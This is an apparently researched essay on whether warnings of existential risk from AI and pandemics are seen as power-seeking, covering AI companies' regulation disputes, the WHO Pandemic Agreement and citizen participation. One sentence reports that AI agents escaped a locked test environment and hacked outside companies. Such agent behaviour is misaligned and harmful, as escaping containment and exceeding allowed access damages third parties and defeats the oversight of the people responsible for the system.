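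Many of the messages explain how climate science works. Others could change what people think scientists want, and the right-hand column suggests how.

| Message | How it might affect perceived intent |
|---|---|
| Climate science receives relatively little funding | Scientists have less money to gain than people think |
| Two former sceptics explain why they changed their minds | The speakers once argued the opposite |
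| Insurers and other large companies rely on climate projections | Companies with money at stake behave as if the scientists are reliable |
| Independent reviewers check the research | Other people can stop a scientist from publishing a bad claim |
| A climate scientist talks about wanting to prevent harm to people and oceans | The scientist simply states a good motive |
| Scientists help their own communities during floods and fires | The scientists do something useful for people like the listener |

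The scientist who talks about preventing harm is van Sebille, whose Dutch experiment found that readers warmed to a professor who cared. If people reason as the theory of costly signals suggests, this message should affect perceived benevolence less than the ones about reviewers or insurance companies, because a speaker gives up nothing by saying it. If people respond mainly to warmth, it could have a larger effect than the others. The texts differ in many other ways, so even a clear difference in their effects would be only weak evidence for either theory.

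The study's results do not appear to have been published yet. Earlier findings are mixed. *Preregistration* cites experiments in which people trusted a fictional scientist more when the scientist admitted the limits of their knowledge, and rated scientists as more trustworthy after reading short biographies of them. But messages written for conservatives did not change conservatives' trust in scientists. In another experiment, by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020), people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to act differently.

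The last result conflicts with the Dutch one, perhaps because the requests differed in size. Replacing garden tiles is a small favour. People who are asked to change how they live have more reason to wonder what the speaker wants, and longtermists usually ask for something on that scale.

If none of the 20 messages worked and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck. The researchers plan to correct for this. The donation measure will also matter, because people can rate a scientist highly without giving anything up. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) found several messages that persuaded Americans but none that increased donations to environmental causes.

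### Testing words against a veto

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read either a shared-project or an expert-project message about existential risk and then asked what they thought the speaker wanted. The closest ones concern climate scientists, whom most people would not suspect of wanting to take charge of the world. A message can make a speaker seem warmer or more consistent without changing whether listeners suspect the speaker of wanting that kind of power.

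A direct test could use the invented appeals for wastewater testing. Some participants would read that the project belongs to everyone, and others that specialists will look after it. Within each group, a random third would also read that a residents' panel can block any spending and that the specialists cannot overrule or dissolve it. Another third would read that the specialists promise to listen to a residents' panel, and the rest would read nothing about a panel. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the specialists mainly want more control over other people.

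If participants reasoned as in the Bayesian example, the words would lower their average estimate by about 2 points, and the veto would lower it by about 23. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the words, but only about 20 for the veto. A study with a few hundred participants could therefore miss the effect of the words, or detect it only because chance had exaggerated it.

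The condition in which the specialists promise to listen would be the most revealing. Speakers can make that promise whether or not they mean it, so in theory it should have little effect. But participants in the carbon-footprint experiments forgave a researcher who changed some light bulbs, and they might be just as satisfied with a promise. If so, a message could change what listeners think the speaker wants, but it would work equally well for speakers who do want power.

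## What happened when people who warned of catastrophe were accused of seeking power?

Most of those experiments used invented speakers with nothing to gain. Heads of AI companies and officials who plan for pandemics do have something to gain, and critics have accused both of using the threat of catastrophe to get power. The record of these disputes shows who made the accusation, when, and whether anyone changed their mind after the accused responded or conceded something, but it can't show how the same critics would have reacted to a different message.

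### The charge against AI companies

AI companies have been accused of seeking power for about as long as they have warned of catastrophe. In May 2023, two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license powerful AI models. That October, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, said that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting rules that serve the industry those rules should restrain. Meta also had a stake in the argument, because it was giving away its own models.

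In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after asking for changes, and the governor vetoed it. If the companies had warned of extinction in order to get regulation, they should have welcomed the bill. Their response is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the charge, though a company could still want only the rules it has helped to write.

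In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), blames the backlash partly on other people's language. He recalls that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He argues that a backlash was inevitable because they sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

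Tone may have played a part. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared AI to a mysterious creature. But Sacks made the same accusation a year later about much drier proposals for audits and risk assessments.

### The employees' letter

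On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Willison (2026).

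This letter is hard to see as regulatory capture, because it proposed no rule that a smaller competitor would have to obey. But the signatories also risked little by signing. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a real slowdown, but they were asking only for the means to slow down later. They also didn't have to defy their employers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says that the world will at some point need to pace AI's progress, and that it hopes to help develop ways to do so. Signing would have been better evidence of sincerity if their employers had opposed it.

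### "The easiest way not to build superintelligence"

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, then proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but Amodei said parts of the second would need government support because they were legally difficult.

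Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking the government for anything. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his argument that because the companies were themselves the frontier, "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree to hold back. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or to create an approval process that would override product liability. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

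Sacks was in effect asking the companies to show they meant what they said by slowing down at their own expense. Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals who carry on, and may not make the world any safer. Its refusal to do so is therefore weak evidence of bad motives, as is a longtermist's refusal of an outside veto.

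In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says but rejects the plan. He argues that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, partly by making competitors adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

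Karpf's most detailed objection is that evaluators will depend on the people they are checking if Anthropic's backers pay them as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, but will eventually apply for a job there if they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also cites a critic of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, who says Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

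Amodei persuaded Karpf that his intentions were good, but Karpf still did not trust the industry to regulate itself. Karpf also doubted that the essay would change many readers' minds about Amodei. He expected those who already thought Amodei was "the good AI guy" to see responsible leadership in it, and those who thought he was a huckster to see further evidence of that.

### Who can afford the rules?

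In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. He still opposed a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable. To show that Anthropic was sincere, he said it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

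VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, mention two recent sacrifices that Amodei described. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule for its most advanced models and delayed the initial training of its next one by six weeks. Six weeks is a significant delay in such a fast industry, but outsiders can't see whether the company needed the time anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who wants much stricter rules, finds Anthropic's overall record mixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

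Sacks called the November plan obvious regulatory capture, arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. For example, a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for one with revenue of $50 million. The argument is sound for any company the law covers, so its force depends on which companies lawmakers include. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter.

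Anyone who judges speakers by their interests should also consider Sacks's. He is a venture capitalist, and he says the rules would hurt start-ups. But neither his interests nor Anthropic's determine whether the point about fixed costs is right or whether AI is dangerous.

### One bill and two opposite complaints

In October, between Amodei's two essays, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek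 to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on AI.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties had introduced in July, and finds it weaker in several ways:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
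- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

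Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on companies' security, but that on the whole Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety.

Sacks attacked the same draft for covering too much. The draft counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does reach more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $5 million in six years.

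Safety advocates therefore suspected Anthropic of trying to escape regulation, while Sacks suspected it of trying to impose regulation on others. Both could be right, because a large company can easily satisfy a rule that would ruin a start-up. But each side took the clauses it already disliked as proof of self-interest, so the accusation is a poor way to judge what was wrong with the bill.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the safety advocates within days. In the reply, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's ideas in legal language, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look. He called the power to halt a model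 substantial and said courts should guard against its abuse. He also promised new wording on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

By the November essay, Amodei was saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. The criticism probably caused at least part of this change, since Cimino had promised to revise the wording in response to it. Mowshowitz, a hostile reader, strongly agreed with all three points, but the change did not settle his wider doubts about the company.

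Bullock was still not satisfied. He said Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things, but people should now judge them by their actions. Amodei replied in December with a long account of his own lobbying, which the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 described in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said he had personally drafted alternative versions of SB 1047 and phoned California's governor. Anthropic had since pushed for laws in five other states that were stronger than the one California eventually passed, and he believed it had played a key part in passing an even stronger law in Illinois. He took responsibility for the leaked draft's overly broad wording on state laws, but said he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill.

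The post drew nearly 1.9 million views and a lot of criticism. One user, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws, and concluded that everything Amodei did was meant to win more power, influence and control over who can develop AI. Others said his real aim was to suppress open-source competitors. Willison records that Anthropic had denied in the summer ever advocating a ban on open-source models.

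Amodei had offered his lobbying as evidence that he acted on his beliefs. That was a reasonable answer to Bullock, who wanted action. But Fateev objected to the lobbying itself, much as one would expect from Ngo's argument about power-gathering methods. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) had already reported in October that politicians in Washington were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability.

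### Whom do people trust on AI?

These quarrels involved people who follow AI policy closely. The public's distrust is broader and less specific. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys of American adults and of AI experts that it had conducted in 2024.

| Little or no confidence in | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
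| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

So a promise of government supervision won't necessarily reassure someone who distrusts the companies. Scientists do much better. In Pew's surveys of 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. But the questions differ, because the one about scientists is close to a question about benevolence, while answers about companies could also reflect doubts about their competence.

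As warnings about AI have grown, Americans have come to trust businesses more to use it responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31% had at least some trust in businesses to do so, up from 21% two years earlier. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites polls from 2023 and 2024 in which 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. It suggests that the figure has probably not fallen since, but for businesses it had fallen by 2025. "Businesses" here includes any firm that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket, so the result is weak evidence of trust in the companies that build it.

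None of these polls included a question about why AI companies warn about extinction. A respondent may distrust a company because it is careless or greedy, without thinking that its warnings are a trick. The polls also all predate the escaped agents, the employees' letter and the leaked bill, any of which could have changed opinions in either direction.

### Should advocates build a mass movement?

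Advocates who don't want to depend on the companies could turn to the public instead. In September 2025 the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a campaign to create popular support could discredit the support that already exists.

Leicht's main example is a proposal to stop US states from regulating AI, which the Senate had removed from a bill that summer by 99 votes to 1. Leicht credits this partly to politicians' belief that opposition to the proposal was genuine. If donors had spent the previous year organising that opposition, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed it as astroturfing, meaning an organised campaign made to look spontaneous. A few thousand activists matter to a senator mostly as a sign of what many other voters think, and they are a much weaker sign if somebody recruited them. Leicht also says senior officials were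 already tracking which groups shared donors.

Leicht also worried that a movement needs a simple, lasting demand, as the Brexit campaign had, but good AI policy keeps changing. Another worry was that people who join because they fear for their jobs or dislike technology companies might take the movement in their own direction, and that its mistakes would damage experts who had nothing to do with them. Leicht accepts that radical activists can help moderates, but only if the public can clearly tell the two apart, which is difficult when they share funders. Leicht prefers small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which began with young people.

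Some readers took this as an insult and asked what right a small circle in San Francisco had to decide who may discuss a danger to everyone's children. Leicht had not said the public should keep quiet, but the objection is fair against any strategy that depends on experts persuading officials in private.

Others thought the alternative had already failed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may only get what it wants by broadening its base. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that hardly any major AI safety organisation had tried coalition-building or activism, so nobody could say that it didn't work. But the same post reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington. Agreeing on a demand is also difficult. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a suggestion that the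 different groups meet regularly to find a common aim, but adds that many people doubt they would.

Events since then have given both sides some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, was paying YouTube creators to make videos about the danger. One of these got 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. The article also reported that wealthy technology donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into the movement. The videos reached people whom the experts had not, but the payments and donations give critics evidence for calling the resulting concern astroturf.

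The leaked bill also weakens one of Leicht's arguments. Leicht gave a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations as an example of a demand that would tie a movement to outdated policy. A year later the same number appeared in Anthropic's draft, which specialists had written, so relying on experts does not prevent the problem. But Encode was among the draft's most effective critics, which fits Leicht's preference for small independent groups. AI safety became much more prominent in politics during the summer of 2026, and Hashim attributes this mainly to the incidents and the employees' warnings, which neither side had planned on.

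### The Pandemic Agreement's denial

Public health officials faced the same suspicion, though they had no product to sell. In March 2021 more than 20 national leaders and the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for a treaty on pandemics. They presented it as a shared project, appealing to solidarity and the idea that nobody is safe until everyone is safe. By the spring of 2022, before negotiators had a full draft, campaigners in several countries were warning that the treaty would let the WHO overrule national governments.

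The WHO repeatedly denied this, and the negotiators eventually put the denial into the treaty. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, states that nothing in it gives the WHO's secretariat or director-general any authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies, or to require measures such as lockdowns, vaccine mandates or bans on travellers.

A legal clause is stronger than a verbal assurance, because a government can cite it if the WHO oversteps. But the clause took nothing away from the WHO, which had never had these powers. It also addresses only the claim about formal authority. Many governments followed the WHO's advice during the Covid pandemic without being obliged to, and the clause wouldn't reassure someone who resented that influence, because it does nothing to limit it.

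The timing of the criticism suggests that the clause did not win over committed opponents. A very similar clause was already in the draft by the spring of 2024. That May, all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden not to support the agreement, partly because they believed it would expand the WHO's authority at the expense of American sovereignty. A year later, 124 countries voted for the final text in committee and none voted against, but 11 abstained, including Italy, which gave national sovereignty as a reason.

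The US government's position is weaker evidence than it looks. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, older rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Their departments said the amended rules would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. But the regulations define the WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, and the WHO's director-general replied that the organization cannot mandate such measures.

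But the amendments and the Pandemic Agreement are separate documents, so rejecting the amendments was not a judgment on the agreement's denial. President Trump had also ordered the country out of the WHO and both sets of talks on his first day in office in January, so the administration had already made up its mind by July. Rubio still cited the wording as a reason to reject the amendments. He complained that they were vague and could lead to responses centred on "political issues like solidarity", although the word "solidarity" was meant to make the project feel like everyone's.

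Opinion polls don't settle whether the denial reassured ordinary people. In 2024 Pew found that about six in ten Americans thought their country benefited from belonging to the WHO, and that Democrats were much more likely to think so than Republicans, but the question didn't cover what the WHO is trying to do or what powers it has. To test the clause's effect, a pollster could show it to a random half of a sample and ask everyone whether the WHO can impose a lockdown, then whether it would like to. The clause might well correct people's beliefs about what the WHO can do without changing their beliefs about what it wants to do.

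In June 2020 the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, launched the "Great Reset", a call to rebuild economies more fairly and sustainably after Covid. Within months, people were sharing claims that an elite was using the pandemic, or had even planned it, to take control of everyone's property and freedom. The claims were false, but the Forum had made them easier to spread by giving a vague programme a name that sounded like a plan, and by announcing it on behalf of people it had not asked.

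### What the cases have in common

| | AI companies | Pandemic Agreement | Great Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could gain from the policy | Companies that can afford to comply | The WHO, through a larger coordinating role; countries that need vaccines | The Forum and its corporate members, through influence |
| What the speakers gave up | Six weeks of training time; access for evaluators, which critics say a company can withdraw | Powers the WHO never had | Nothing obvious |
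| When the suspicion began | By 2023, three years before Amodei's two essays | By 2022, before a full draft | Within months, drawing on older distrust of Davos |

Critics suspected the WHO of seeking power even though it sells nothing and its staff would not get rich from a treaty, so a speaker can attract this suspicion without a commercial motive. The AI companies do have a commercial motive, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of their wealth, their political access and a technology that frightens people.

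People also suspected AI companies and the WHO before the messages meant to answer that suspicion appeared. LeCun made his accusation in 2023, before Amodei's essays, and people accused the WHO before anyone had drafted the Pandemic Agreement, so these texts can't have caused those accusations. The later messages may still have made matters worse. Rubio's complaint about solidarity and the reaction to Amodei's account of his lobbying are signs that they sometimes did, although people who were already hostile might have objected to anything.

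Mowshowitz was the only critic who clearly welcomed a concession, after Anthropic changed its position on state laws. He had asked for specific changes to a specific text and could check whether he got them. Amodei could not have satisfied Fateev by redrafting, because Fateev wanted him to have less influence over the law. Nor could the WHO have redrafted the agreement to satisfy the senators, who wanted the United States to stay out of it.

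## When is it honest to call long-term concern a shared project?

A speaker who calls a project "shared" could mean that everyone benefits from it, that everyone is represented in it, or that everyone helps decide on it. When the leaders who proposed a pandemic treaty said that nobody is safe until everyone is safe, they described only who would benefit. A flood barrier protects a whole town even if a distant ministry builds it without asking anyone. If the ministry answers to elected politicians, the residents are also represented, but they help decide only if they can, for instance, vote on where the barrier goes. Someone who hears "this project belongs to all of us" may expect a say in the decisions and get only the benefit.

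The 2023 post about longtermists and power ran into this problem when its writer first said that "we" meant everyone, then agreed that "on behalf of everyone" was more accurate. One reader thought the change made little difference. Even a perfect machine that could find out what every person wants and combine the answers fairly could make terrible decisions for animals and future people, who can't tell it anything. Giving someone like St Francis extra votes on behalf of animals would cause new trouble, because voters would resent having to go vegan and would ask who had appointed him.

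Calling long-term concern a shared project doesn't give future people a voice, and neither does saying that others look after their interests. But the difference matters a great deal to people alive today, because someone who helps decide can say no, while someone whose interests others look after may hear about the decision only afterwards. Future people can at most be represented, and only weakly, since they can't choose or dismiss their representatives. In Wales, for example, living legislators created the post of Future Generations Commissioner.

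Even the claim that everyone benefits can be false. Pandemic prevention probably helps nearly everyone, but a policy that raises taxes now to help people in the year 3000 leaves some people today worse off, and they are the audience for the message.

### From manipulation to control

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The paper covers American programmes to fight poverty and rebuild run-down neighbourhoods, and arranges what officials called participation on a ladder with eight rungs. The right-hand column applies each rung to the wastewater scheme.

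| Rung | What citizens get | Wastewater testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Committee seats meant to win their support | Residents lend their names to a finished plan |
| 2. Therapy | Activities meant to correct their attitudes | Workshops to cure residents of their fear of science |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no way to answer back | A leaflet listing the test sites |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance that it will matter | A survey about privacy |
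| 5. Placation | The right to advise officials, who can refuse | A panel recommends sites and the scientists choose |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules neither side can change alone | Panel and scientists must agree on each site |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the seats, or a veto | The panel can block any site |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of the programme | Residents hire the scientists and can fire them |

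Arnstein calls rungs 3 to 5 of her ladder tokenism and thinks citizens have real power only from partnership upwards. On this ladder, the EU's panel on fairness between generations was placation, because the Commission could reject its advice. One reader of the 2023 post suggested that longtermists should invite everyone to discuss what the human future should be, which would be consultation.

The invented shared-project appeal for wastewater testing combines several levels of participation. Its panel has real power because it decides where to test and who may see the results. But people who come to a local meeting are only consulted, and nobody asks residents whether to spend $10 billion a year at all. Saying "We will all decide" would be roughly true of the test sites but false of the budget.

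Events in New Haven, Connecticut, show how far apart the rungs can be. Officials there called a meeting about a federal grant application they had already drafted, and asked 300 residents to vote by show of hands on each part of it, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who was in favour of motherhood. The residents angrily demanded control, and their organisation eventually received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and 11 of the 21 seats on the board, though the city council kept a final veto.

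Only about 15 of the first 75 cities in this federal programme shared much power with residents, and all but one of those did so because angry residents forced them to. Longtermists are unlikely to face similar pressure, because hardly anyone has heard of them. They would have to offer power without being asked, which Arnstein thought powerful people seldom do.

Acting on everyone's behalf also ranks poorly on the ladder. In the 1960s the union leader Walter Reuther recommended that an elite group from business, finance and local government make decisions for citizens. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* classes his proposal as tokenism.

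Consultation can still be useful. Planners in Denver saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents, and assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that these shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their wage cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Officials who consult people are being honest only if they tell them it is a consultation.

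The ladder has a more serious limitation for long-term policy. Arnstein contrasts powerless citizens with powerful officials, but even today's poorest residents are powerful compared with people born in 2300. A panel could reach the top rung and use its control to shift burdens onto people in the next century.

### Whose idea of catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) want ordinary people to have real power over how humanity deals with existential risk. Both worked at research centres devoted to the subject, at Oxford and Cambridge, so their criticism came from inside the field.

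They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated this research. It combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, no matter who experiences it. The approach affects even the definition of the problem, since Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without much new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Many people who support this work because they want to prevent nuclear war would be surprised that it also aims to prevent the other outcome.

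Ord's later definition leaves humanity's "potential" unspecified. Cremer and Kemp object that in his book *The Precipice*, Ord then describes that potential with much the same vision of enhanced people spreading through space. They also distrust his estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Such a number makes a personal judgment look scientific, and journalists often report it as the chance of extinction, although it also covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

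Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share the techno-utopian vision is indirect. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, a much broader view than total utilitarianism. In another, 90% of the 760 transhumanists who responded were men. Neither survey measured what future the public wants, and Cremer and Kemp call for research on that question. They add that an unrepresentative view may still be right, but they think it is dangerous for a few people with such a view to have so much influence over everyone's fate.

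Governments could use fear of extinction to justify emergency powers and then keep them. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, in case somebody invents a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is weak evidence that the powers cause deaths, because governments may use more of them when their response is already failing.

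Cremer and Kemp's main proposals are:

- Study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.
- State the moral assumptions behind every analysis of risk.
- Bring people with different values and backgrounds into the field.
- Put policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies, then wait for a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them.

The last proposal would give citizens something like a veto, which ranks high on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. But Cremer and Kemp don't say who would convene the assemblies, or which country's citizens would have to approve a policy that affects the whole world.

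One critic replied that the techno-utopian assumptions are unnecessary, because anyone who thinks that most value lies in the future and that we must protect it will reach similar conclusions. That may be so, but many people don't hold those beliefs either. Another critic argued that making funding decisions democratically would rule out long shots and neglected causes. This is a good reason to let private donors back unpopular research, and donors who want that freedom can keep it by calling the project their own.

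Readers also discussed letting a citizens' assembly divide Open Philanthropy's budget for existential risk, with the foundation's own researchers advising it. The foundation would lose little by asking if the assembly divided the money much as it does, and it would learn from a very different division that its priorities are less widely shared than it hoped. The researchers would have to be careful, though, because an assembly that heard only from them might copy their priorities.

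In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them. This is one side's account, and the paper thanks almost two dozen reviewers. But people can hardly share in a project if they might lose their grants for criticising it.

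### What governments may ask of the living

Shulman and Thornley would leave the decisions to ordinary democratic governments and limit what longtermists ask those governments to do. They think longtermists would give up little by doing this, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

Their main estimate depends on forecasts of disasters that have never happened, but they also give a simpler calculation based on Covid. They use an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics this damaging have happened about once a century, which suggests a risk of about 1% a year. Lowering that risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year (0.002 × $16 trillion), more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

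The same method works for wastewater testing alone. The network would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, or about $12 billion a year over a decade. If a Covid-sized pandemic costs $16 trillion and happens once a century, the average cost is $160 billion a year. Ignoring discounting, the network would pay for itself if it prevented about one such pandemic in 13. The once-a-century rate is based on very few events, but even if the true rate were half that, preventing two in 13 would be enough.

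Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more, but should not lobby governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens will accept.

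One of their reasons is that going further would add little safety, because preventive measures overlap. Suppose engineered germs pose a 1% risk of existential catastrophe, and safer research and early detection would each halve it to 0.5% on their own. Together they would reduce it to 0.25%, so the second measure would remove only half as much risk as it would have alone.

This will not satisfy a strong longtermist. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, removing that last 0.25% would save 250 billion of them in expectation. Such a person has to accept that other people's refusal matters. Shulman and Thornley think it does, because longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. Longtermists also have a practical reason, since people who fear that longtermists would impose heavy burdens on them may keep longtermists out of politics altogether, which would be worse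 for the future too. A mere promise to respect the limit isn't credible, so it helps that Shulman and Thornley also want to write the limit into law.

### May an advocate leave out the far future?

The limit applies to what longtermists ask for but not to the reasons they give, so an advocate could argue for wastewater testing by talking only about Covid, even if they support it mainly out of concern for people in the year 3000.

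This can be honest, because people often support the same law for different reasons, and a listener can check the Covid calculation without knowing the speaker's philosophy. Longtermists who think cost-benefit analysis bores or even repels voters can use more inspiring language to campaign for policies that pass it.

However, listeners have to take a speaker's word for some things, such as how much a programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A speaker who believes that 10¹⁴ lives depend on the programme may be tempted to exaggerate. Shulman and Thornley handle this well because their chapter is openly about how longtermists should pursue their aims, so readers can take those aims into account when judging the numbers.

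An advocate's reasons can also change their advice. Ord estimates about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century, but only about a 0.1% chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential. Someone who wants to protect living people would therefore give nuclear war a high priority, while a strong longtermist with the same budget would probably move some of the money to AI and pandemics. A minister who asks for advice on keeping citizens safe should know which aim the adviser has.

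Shulman and Thornley say that refuges could protect only a small share of those living when a serious catastrophe struck. An advocate who told taxpayers that refuges would protect their families would mislead nearly all of them. So an advocate can honestly leave out the far future if the policy is worth its cost to the audience anyway and the advocate will give their other reasons when asked.

### When should experts lead?

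Some decisions can't wait until everyone has been consulted. The EU's panel took weeks to produce its advice, and a new virus could spread around the world in that time. But citizens can decide in advance who may act in an emergency, for how long, and who will check on them. This is better than writing the rules in a panic. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp say it still underpins much of the country's surveillance.

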